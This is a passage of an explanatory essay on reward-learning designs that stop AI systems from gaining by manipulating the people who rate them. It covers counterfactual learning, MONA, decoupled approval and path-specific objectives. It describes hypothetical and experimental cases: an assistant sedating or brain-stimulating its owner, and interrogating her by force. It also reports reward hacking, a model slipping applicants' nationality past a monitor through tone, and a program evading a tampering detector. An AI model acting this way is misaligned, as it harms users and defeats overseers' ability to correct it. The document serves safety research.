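The addicted man may prefer no treatment today and also wish he didn't have that preference, but his ratings don't record that wish. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, calls preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences. One of its examples is a person with racist instincts who wants to be rid of them.

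Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, could distinguish the two cases. The man wants to become someone who values treatment, whereas the owner doesn't want to become someone who enjoys being modified. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent this difference directly because its reward functions rate steps in the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding ratings of those changes.

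Some people lack the helpful meta-preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who made this way of thinking influential, also described a willing addict, who is content to want the drug. The willing addict's meta-preferences would rule out treatment. A system could also change a person's meta-preferences along with her other preferences, so that she wanted the drug and was proud of wanting it. Her original meta-preferences would have ruled this out, but relying on them again favours the original person over the modified one.

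Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do. It estimates what would make the person's life go well and pursues that estimate, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict among her urges, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she regrets the outcome at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system shifts her preferences.
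- Epistemic integrity forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping her options open when the system isn't sure what she wants.

The modified owner could easily satisfy several of these conditions. She may have no inner conflict, and she counts as endorsing the outcome because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by her final preferences. Epistemic integrity would rule out implanting a false memory, but not implanting an electrode that does not change her beliefs. Much of the protection therefore depends on bounded influence.

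That constraint compares her expected preferences under the system's plan with those under a baseline, such as no intervention or, for a pupil, lessons from a human tutor. It then caps the difference at each step and in total. Because the formula compares averages, a plan equally likely to make the owner love solitude or hate it could leave her average preference unchanged and count as no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

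The addicted man is harder to accommodate because he needs a large change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, and that helping someone may require intervening. They sketch their framework without experiments and leave others to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the caps. They present the five constraints as one possible set.

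### Consent before the change

When a patient is unconscious, doctors may ask what she would have agreed to. The same idea could justify treating the addicted man if he would consent with full information, a clear head and time to think. Some designs for learning rewards similarly optimise for what a person would have said without the system's influence.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that informed preferences are a reasonable target when someone is only learning what she wanted all along. But informed preferences don't settle what to do when they change, since she may have been well informed both before and after. *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that choosing calm reflection over passion is itself a meta-preference, so the conditions for counting a preference as informed are also open to dispute. Even if she would have agreed to the change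 under those conditions, that doesn't mean she did agree to it.

Actual consent in advance avoids the guesswork. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to be released. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier consent supports refusing. But Alice may have recovered, or decided that the diet was making her miserable, and an assistant that always obeyed the earlier instruction would treat a considered change of mind as a lapse.

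If a change is reversible, nobody has to rely on a single promise. The owner could agree to a month of brain stimulation on condition that a doctor then switches it off and asks whether she wants to continue. When she answered, she would remember the month but no longer be receiving stimulation. This wouldn't work for months of coaching, which nobody can switch off. It could also fail a patient who uses stimulation to treat severe depression, because without it she may feel too hopeless to ask for it back.

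## Reward learning that gains nothing from changing the person

In the designs discussed so far, the system tries to raise a person's approval, so it can gain by changing the person. A system could instead treat approval as evidence about something else, just as a parent reads a thermometer to check whether a child has a fever. Holding the thermometer over a candle would raise the reading, but the parent would learn nothing about the child.

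Everitt and colleagues examine designs of this kind and a simpler one that judges every plan by the system's current reward function. They use the grid world with diamonds and rocks to work out what each design would do.

### Five designs in one grid world

The version used here has adjustable weights and lets the program deliver one diamond and two rocks. The user wants +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with the opposite weights. Visiting the user corrects the weights, and the flipping squares change them. The user's square is directly below the starting square and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the short route to the diamond and rocks goes through the user's square, though the program can also walk around it.

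In the table, the last column gives the value of the delivered objects under the weights that the user wants.

| Design | What the program maximises | What it does | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | The rewards it will receive | Sets both weights to +1 and delivers everything | −1 |
| Current reward, planning for changes | Future states, scored with today's weights | Avoids the user and the flipping squares, and delivers rocks | −2 |
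| Current reward, ignoring changes | The same, as if the weights would never change | Passes through the user's square and delivers the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | What the user wants, as far as it can tell | Goes to the user at once, then delivers the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward that a fixed, safe policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and delivers the diamond | 1 |

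### Scoring the future with today's reward function

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. He proposed that such a program should evaluate possible futures with the reward function it has when it makes the plan. An ordinary reward maximiser adds up R(Sₜ; wₜ) over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state of the grid and wₜ are the reward function's weights at that step. Under Schmidhuber's rule, a program planning at step k adds up R(Sₜ; wₖ) instead. Flipping a weight changes wₜ at later steps but not wₖ, so it adds nothing to the total.

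But the program plans again at every step, using the weights it has at that point. It might push rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues distinguish programs that plan for such reversals from programs that ignore them.

A program that plans for them predicts that a visit to the user would lead it to deliver the diamond, which today's weights score at −1. It therefore avoids the user and delivers rocks. Claim 2 states that the only instrumental goal such a program can have for its reward function is to preserve it. The claim depends on three assumptions:

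- The reward function is private, which means that it affects the world only through the program's actions.
- It carries no information about how the world will change.
- Rewards depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force at the time.

Everitt and colleagues give examples of how these assumptions can fail. A system might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something useful from how the user reacts.

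Even if all three hold, a system can have a reason to modify a person in order to preserve its reward function. Suppose the household assistant's reward function wrongly favours burnt toast, and the assistant expects its owner to correct this at breakfast. It would score higher under its current reward function if it gave her a sedative that kept her in bed. Claim 2 rules out tampering to get easier rewards, but not drugging the owner to prevent a correction.

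If a program ignores reversals, it plans as if its current weights will guide all its later actions. It starts delivering rocks by the short route, which takes it through the user's square. The visit corrects its weights, so at the next step it makes a new plan and heads for the diamond. According to Claim 3, such a program has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, as long as the function is private and rewards depend only on the state.

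This program succeeds partly because the user stands in its path. It has no incentive to avoid or seek a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would miss the correction and deliver rocks. The household assistant would likewise accept its owner's complaint about the toast but not ask whether she liked it.

The training method may also determine which of the two kinds of program results, without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard methods, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning values an action as if the best available actions will follow it, and may ignore later changes. SARSA values an action by what the system actually goes on to do, and some variants may plan for those changes.

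### Treating feedback as evidence

A direct learner tries to maximise the reward the user intended. It never observes that reward, so it treats weights, ratings and other feedback as evidence of it.

Suppose the program starts out 80 percent sure that the user wants rocks and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she wants diamonds. If it delivers the two rocks without asking, the expected value is

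0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

If it visits the user first, it can deliver whatever she wants and expect

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.

If the program steps on the flipping squares instead, the weights change but the user's wishes don't, so it can still expect only 1.2. If it can tell honest feedback from feedback it has corrupted, the honest feedback raises that expectation by 0.6 and the corrupted feedback adds nothing. Everitt and colleagues therefore predict that a direct learner will go to a user it knows to be trustworthy as soon as possible, and will not learn from a source it knows to be unreliable.

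The general result (Claim 4) is that the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. This requires assumptions similar to the earlier ones, namely that feedback does not directly affect the world or carry information about how the world will change, and that rewards do not depend on feedback.

A direct learner has to include, in each imagined future, what it would learn along the way. A programmer could easily leave this out by having the system make its best guess at the intended reward and then score every imagined future with that guess. The result would be a current-reward program that ignores changes, and it would have no reason to visit the user.

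The best-known version of direct learning is a game between a person and a robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour. A robot that adopted the goals it inferred might watch its owner make coffee and end up wanting coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, a number θ determines the reward function, and only the person knows θ. Both players receive the same reward, which gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it.

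In one example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that learned only that she prefers staples would then make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot would gain nothing by forcing her to make two paperclips, because a paperclip would still be worth only 0.49.

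*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts these games with ordinary training on human feedback. Developers usually learn a reward function first and then optimise it, whereas in the game the reward function is an unknown part of the environment. Solving the game therefore takes a lot of computation. The number of actions that an earlier method had to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Their method also does not require the person to be perfectly rational.

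### Learning that the system can rig

A system can appear to be learning its goal while choosing it. *Rigged reward learning* describes a domestic robot with a switch that lets its owner choose between tidying and cooking. Since cooking brings more reward, the robot may set the switch to "cook" itself or manipulate the owner's choice. A discussion under *Why we want unbiased learning processes* explains that the robot in such a design can influence the owner's answer, so the answer is not a fact that it discovers.

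Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made this idea precise. In their account, a learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability, based on the complete history h of what the system did and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come only from facts about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

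where the sum runs over all possible environments μ. The system's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to that environment.

Unriggable learning meets a weaker condition. The system's expected reward function, which is an average over everything that might happen, must be the same whatever policy the system follows. A process that fails this condition is riggable.

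Armstrong and colleagues illustrate all three terms with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. A child who aims to be a banker will earn a reward of 10, and one who aims to be a doctor will earn 1.

- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing a parent means choosing a career.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The child can't push the average towards banking, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career.
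- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

A system that can rig its learning may knowingly choose an action that lowers its reward under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother takes away 1 point whichever career the child ends up with. The child will still ask her, because banking then earns 9 points, while the father's answer earns 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable learning process will never accept a certain loss of this kind.

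Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a program will play white or black at chess, and the program is normally rewarded when its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards. Either way, it has a 50 percent chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the average doesn't change. But after a swap, it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

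### What the user would have said otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues fix influenceable learning by using a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under different circumstances. If designers tell a system to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the message itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that person would have written if the system had never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging the message, because a forgery is no evidence of what the person would have written.

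Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to the grid world. The designers choose a safe policy of walking to the user and staying there. The program learns how the user makes corrections, predicts that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and delivers the diamond. Their Claim 5 is that such a program's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This claim requires the same three assumptions as Claim 2.

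Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small grid world based on the career example. From the start, money is one square up, a stethoscope one square down, the father one square left and the mother two squares right. Each step costs 0.1, and a learner that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual learner treats the mother's answer as correct because the safe policy is to walk to her. They trained each learner 1,000 times in each situation. The table gives the value of the best policy for each learner.

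| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner, by its own reckoning | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first situation, the ordinary learner walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, while the counterfactual learner goes straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner asks neither and takes the money, because it can count half of the banker's reward as long as it doesn't ask. An assistant with this fault might avoid asking its owner a question because it predicts an unwelcome answer. In the third situation, the ordinary learner asks the father because he is closer, and half the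 time he disagrees with the mother.

The mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose a safe policy that leads to her. If they had chosen one that leads to the father, his answer would have been the standard. The counterfactual learner can protect an answer from the system's influence, but designers still have to decide whose answer to protect and under what circumstances.

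### When the person is part of the world

The user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is a square that never moves, and nothing the program does can make it happy or miserable. An assistant can affect the feelings of an owner who lives with it, and the assumptions behind Claim 4 fit her badly.

Feedback would have to affect the world only through what the assistant does with it. But if the owner says she had a pleasant evening, her husband may hear it and stop offering to cook. The assistant could then have a reason to influence what she says because of that effect, even if it learned nothing from her words.

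Her feedback would also have to carry no information about how the world will change, but what a person wants helps determine what she does. If she says she hates the new curtains, the assistant learns something about its task and also that she may soon take them down. It could question her to predict her behaviour, including whether she is about to switch it off. The assumption that rewards don't depend on feedback fails if she cares about the feedback itself, for example because she wants to be able to complain and be heard.

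Everitt and colleagues accept that many situations will not fully satisfy their assumptions and recommend judging each case separately. Some violations may be harmless, because a slight side effect of a complaint gives the assistant only a slight reason to influence the complaint.

A more serious problem arises when the reward concerns the person's state of mind. It is easiest to see in another design, which Everitt and colleagues take from a 2012 proposal by Hibbard. This design addresses input tampering by basing the reward on what the system believes about the world instead of on what the camera shows. A program that has taped pictures of diamonds over its camera believes that they are fake, so its belief about the goal area doesn't change and it gains no reward. An assistant that forced its owner to smile would also believe that she was no happier. The method works only if the reward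 function can interpret the system's beliefs correctly.

Now suppose the assistant stimulates her brain and she becomes truly content. It believes that she is content, and it is right. If it has learned from honest feedback that contentment is what matters, the path from its action to its reward is

action → owner's contentment → reward.

The stimulation changes the target but leaves the evidence about it intact. Claim 4 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a system's reasons to tamper with feedback. Even if the learning process were uninfluenceable, the assistant would still have a reason to fit the electrode. This is an inference from the structure of these designs. Everitt and colleagues don't state it, though they do say that their methods leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

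Direct learning can still help if the learner is unsure whether the owner values contentment regardless of its cause. It then has a reason to ask before fitting an electrode, and she can refuse. But it can learn only reward functions that its designers included as possibilities. If all of these depend solely on how content she is, it cannot learn from her refusal that the cause matters.

A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* points out that both players in the cooperative game can see the state of the world, but only the person knows θ. Whatever in her mind holds θ must therefore lie outside that state, and the model may have no way to represent an action that manipulates it. If so, the robot has no incentive to change her wishes partly because it has no way to change them in the model. The reader suggests adding a hidden state for the person that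 the robot's actions can affect.

Even with such a state, the game would need a rule for what to do when θ changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat θ as fixed, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still gives the person an objective that she knows from the start. A fixed target can trap people, as it trapped Bob in his conspiracy theories. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then keep encouraging those patterns, which harms him even though the chatbot has no reason to corrupt his feedback.

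### Mistaken models, forced answers and ignored corrections

A direct learner depends on a model of how people's feedback relates to what they want. Everitt and colleagues explain that it can't check this model against results because it never observes the intended reward. Designers therefore have to supply the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approach can use the common assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but this may not hold for someone whose feedback the system has corrupted.

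Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its owner likes burnt dinners. Its model says that people who like a dinner praise it 90 percent of the time, and people who dislike it praise it 10 percent of the time. If she praises a burnt dinner, the assistant raises its estimate to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent.

But suppose the assistant had asked a misleading question that makes 80 percent of people who dislike a dinner praise it. The correct estimate would then be about 11 percent. The assistant couldn't recognise that the praise was bad evidence, because its model didn't include the effect of the question.

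Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that existing methods for inferring goals assumed that people act optimally, which is clearly false, but that listing all human biases also seemed hard. He discussed an attempt to learn the biases with neural networks instead. A summary from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford describes work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning a person's values and biases together. This is difficult because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and biases. An owner who keeps eating cake may like cake and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. A reader of *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers this a fairly minor failing, since a machine can hardly work out what someone wants if she can't do so herself.

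Even with better models, the incentive to extract information would remain. Everitt and colleagues warn that a direct learner might forcefully interrogate the user. In the earlier example, an honest answer was worth 0.6, so the program would accept any loss smaller than that to get one. Whether the assistant would frighten its owner into answering quickly depends on how much it thinks she minds being frightened, which it may not have learned yet. It could also have a reason to give her a drug that made her speak more frankly. That would change her brain to make her feedback more accurate, which Claim 4 permits.

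Both kinds of uninfluenceable learner can also ignore real corrections. A direct learner disregards feedback that it considers uninformative, which is sensible if the feedback is wrong but dangerous if the learner's model is wrong. A counterfactual learner may disregard a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, an assistant might cook its owner a dish she has never eaten, and she discovers that she hates it. If the safe policy would never have served the dish, she would not have complained under that policy, so the learner may ignore her complaint.

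If people could change the learning process while the system runs, they could fix such mistakes, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that this would almost certainly make the process riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of their designs, so that the system learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever alter the learning process. It would then have no reason to resist an alteration, and the user could freeze the reward function at its current setting if the learning began to cause trouble.

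The remaining difficulty in counterfactual learning is predicting how a person would answer if the system had never influenced her. Everitt and colleagues think a system could learn this if people's reactions arise from stable causes that work the same way under the safe policy. The user in the grid world sets two weights by one rule, but for a real person the system would need a causal model of how its actions affect her preferences. Ward and colleagues report that researchers have inferred such a model from interactions between a user and a content recommender, but only in a toy environment.

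The safe policy is hard to choose as well. If the assistant stays switched off, its owner never gives feedback on its work, but if it does even a little housework, it has already begun to influence her. The prediction also becomes less certain with time. After five years, she may have changed jobs, moved and had a child, partly because the assistant made her life easier. The assistant then has to predict what she would have wanted in a life she never led, and nobody can check that prediction by asking her.

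## Limiting which effects on people the system may optimise

A less ambitious approach than counterfactual learning still rewards the assistant for its owner's actual reactions but leaves some of its effects on her out of its training or planning. The assistant may still change her, but it should gain little or nothing by doing so.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In the ten-step example, modifying the owner earned more than housework only from the third step, because the two preparation steps earned 0.2 each while housework earned 0.35. If training counted only the next step's reward, the assistant would have no reason to start the preparation. But it would also have no reason to do useful work whose reward comes later, such as cooking a week's meals on Sunday.

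Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training looks only one step ahead, while an overseer judges how useful each action will be in the long run. In an ordinary system, training favours the action a that maximises

(reward now) + (expected total of all later rewards).

Under MONA, it favours the action that maximises

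r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the Sunday cooking earns 0.2 in smiles that day. The overseer sees that it will improve the week's dinners and adds 0.3, for a total of 0.5, which is more than ordinary housework scores. Ordering a muscle stimulator also earns 0.2, but the overseer sees no use for one and adds nothing, so the order scores less than housework. The main advantage of this approach over a ban or a penalty is that she doesn't have to suspect what the stimulator is for.

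Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show which incentives remain under MONA. When a MONA system chooses an action, it can have an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the action she is evaluating.

### Three tests and a follow-up

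Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. The methods differed only in whether later rewards could affect how the system learned earlier actions.

In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor code could pass. This resembles modifying a rater, since an early action lowers the standard for a later one. The MONA model earned less reward, but its code did better on tests it hadn't written.

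In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone instead. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and stressed how little an English applicant with identical finances had left to spend. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and they were about as accurate as possible without it.

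The third was a small grid world in which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. The MONA program pushed in one box, as intended.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid world. It gives reward hacking rates of 91.5 percent for ordinary training and 0 percent for MONA, but these figures come from results the original team had released, so they aren't an independent replication. The original program received approval calculated from the desired behaviour, and the follow-up also tried overseers that had to learn what to approve. In a small pilot with the best of these, the program never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with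 99.9 percent under perfect approval. MONA's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how good the overseer's judgement is.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends frequent feedback on intermediate steps as a remedy for systems that act over long periods. The MONA tests suggest that this feedback isn't enough by itself, because the ordinary systems also received it and still learned to cheat.

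It also matters whether the overseer approves an action before or after seeing its results. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision. The system learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the loans again. An overseer who waited to see how the owner's evening went before approving the assistant's actions would make a similar mistake, because a forced smile could then count in favour of the actions that led to it.

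### What one-step training leaves open

MONA rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Byrnes objects to MONA because of this loss of long-term planning.

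How much a system loses under MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval always equals the future reward that the best possible behaviour would bring, MONA finds the best behaviour. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would earn, the system does at least as well as the expert. No real overseer could give such exact approval. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

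The protection also depends on how much work counts as one step. If the designers scored three days of the assistant's work as one step, modification would earn 1.4 and housework 1.05, so one-step training would favour modification. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge well.

Even a small step may be enough if the equipment is already in place. If a patient has a brain implant, raising the current could earn a reward of 1.0 at once, compared with 0.35 for honest help. The overseer would again have to recognise the trick, and then subtract more than 0.65 to make it score below honest help. A misleading question about last night's dinner takes only a few seconds and needs no equipment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering its users, because it can do so in a single reply. Williams and colleagues' chatbot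 learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when training looked only one or two steps ahead.

MONA also does not undo changes that have already happened to an overseer. Suppose the owner approves the assistant's actions herself, and a careless remark has left her remembering burnt dinners as delicious. The assistant had no reason to plan this, but it now has a reason to burn dinner. A separate overseer who never deals with the assistant would be harder to influence, but she would know less about what the owner likes.

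Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. A system might still carry out the first part of a trick because that part happens to look useful, or pursue a goal it acquired elsewhere in training.

### Asking about an action the system didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses tampering that works within a single step. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a person about the other. Training then uses the person's answer to adjust how likely the system is to choose the action it asked about.

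Suppose the household assistant can either cook for its owner or stimulate her brain. Her honest ratings are 6 for cooking and 0 for stimulation, but stimulation makes her add 10 points to every rating she gives that evening.

| Action taken | Her rating of cooking | Her rating of stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 16 | 10 |

If the assistant always asks about what it has just done, it gets 6 for cooking and 10 for stimulation, so training favours stimulation. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of which action it takes, and stimulates her half the time, cooking gets an average rating of (6 + 16) / 2 = 11 and stimulation gets (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. Cooking is rated 6 points higher, as it would be with honest ratings. If the assistant stimulates her with probability p, the averages are 6 + 10p and 10p, and the gap is still 6.

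Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if tampering adds the same amount to every answer, whatever the question, the average training update is the same as with honest feedback. The extra points raise the ratings of both actions equally, because the choice of question is independent of the choice of action.

People may not change so evenly. Armstrong's yes-man, who approves of anything, roughly fits the assumption, but his engineered fanatic doesn't. Suppose stimulation makes the owner rate stimulation at 10 but leaves her rating of cooking at 6. The average rating of stimulation is then 10p, which exceeds 6 when p is above 0.6. Training makes stimulation rarer below that point and more common above it. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that their method could still work if the system seldom chooses them.

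A permanent change is worse, because asking about a different action would no longer help. If one accidental stimulation made the owner permanently enthusiastic about being stimulated, she would rate stimulation at 10 from then on, whatever the assistant had just done.

The method also makes the overseer's job harder, because she has to judge actions she never sees carried out and predict where they would have led. The proof assumes that her honest judgements are accurate.

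### Feedback that a program can knock over

To test the method, the researchers needed a simulation in which a program could interfere with its feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built one called *REALab*. The program collects apples in three-dimensional rooms, and its feedback number is represented by the distance between two blocks that it can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings. Kumar and colleagues meant these changes to represent, among other things, temporary and lasting influence on a person who gives an assistant feedback.

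In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The table gives the results that Uesato and colleagues reported. The two approval rows come from one family of learning methods.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
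| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the program couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

In the last row, the program tampered in about 6 percent of episodes even though it had nothing to gain from it. Decoupled approval reached the same rate, but most of the improvement came from switching to approval with one-step training, before any decoupling. Those programs tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, rather than seeking them out. With a second family of methods, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

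The detector failed even though it had caught every case of tampering by an earlier program. During training, the new program learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the overseer was far more reliable than a person would be. Kumar and colleagues argue that corrupted readings can represent changed preferences, because a system receives only the answers in either case. But moving a block can't show which of a real person's opinions would change or by how much.

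Farquhar and colleagues later described their failed frozen-model version of the loan test as conceptually related to decoupled approval. It didn't test decoupled approval directly, because it scored the action the system had taken and based that score on the action's outcome.

### Ignoring reward that arrives through her opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let a system plan many steps ahead but make it ignore reward that arrives through a chosen variable. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a suitable reward for. Political views are an example, since few people would want an engineer to decide which views a system should encourage.

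An ordinary system scores an action a by the reward U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the value the delicate variable would take after that action. A path-specific objective uses U(a, Z₀) instead, where Z₀ is the value the variable would have taken after some default action.

In the earlier ten-step comparison, an ordinary system earned 90 for modifying the owner, because she approved once modified, and 60 for leaving her alone. If her opinions are the delicate variable and the default is to leave her alone, the system has to score modification using the opinions she would have if left alone. Modifying her then earns 0, while leaving her alone still earns 60.

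Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrate the idea with a program whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the program can push them into a river. An ordinary program pushes the person in and takes the short path. A program with the person's position as its delicate variable scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path. It has no incentive to push the person in or to pull them out.

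Using this method on a real person would require a causal model of how actions, opinions and rewards affect one another. The designers would have to choose which variables are delicate, measure or estimate them, and predict how they would develop by default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest making this prediction by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or assuming it stays the same. Experiments alone generally can't determine the required effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

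Choosing which variables to treat as delicate is especially hard for the household assistant. If only the owner's opinions are delicate, the assistant can still earn reward by moving her facial muscles. If her contentment is delicate too, the assistant earns no reward for making her content with a good dinner. If her contentment counted only when it came through the state of the home, the assistant could still use laughing gas.

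A system can also change people without having any incentive to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt simulated a recommendation service whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little effect on the accuracy of the recommendations, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the program chose topics at random. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers give the example of a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting. A system built only to interest this user would radicalise them as a side effect.

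### Penalising shifts in preferences

A penalty can also cover side effects, because it depends on how much a person changes, not why. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates how users' preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it.

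The researchers then need a standard for acceptable change. They use two: the preferences a user started with, and the "natural" preferences the user would develop if a program recommended items at random. The recommender's objective for each step becomes

r(current preferences) + ν₁ r(starting preferences) + ν₂ r(natural preferences),

where r is how engaging the chosen item is to someone with those preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. A recommender that makes users love something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

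The experiments used simulated users whose preferences the researchers could observe. The table gives the average total engagement under each set of preferences, with equal weights in the penalised versions.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
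| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty for changing users, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving their preferences towards one narrow region. The one-step recommender shifted them the same way, but less, so a short planning horizon didn't prevent the problem. With the penalty, the long-term recommender scored best by both the starting and the natural preferences.

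Limiting these effects reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. A company that earns money from engagement may be reluctant to accept that reduction.

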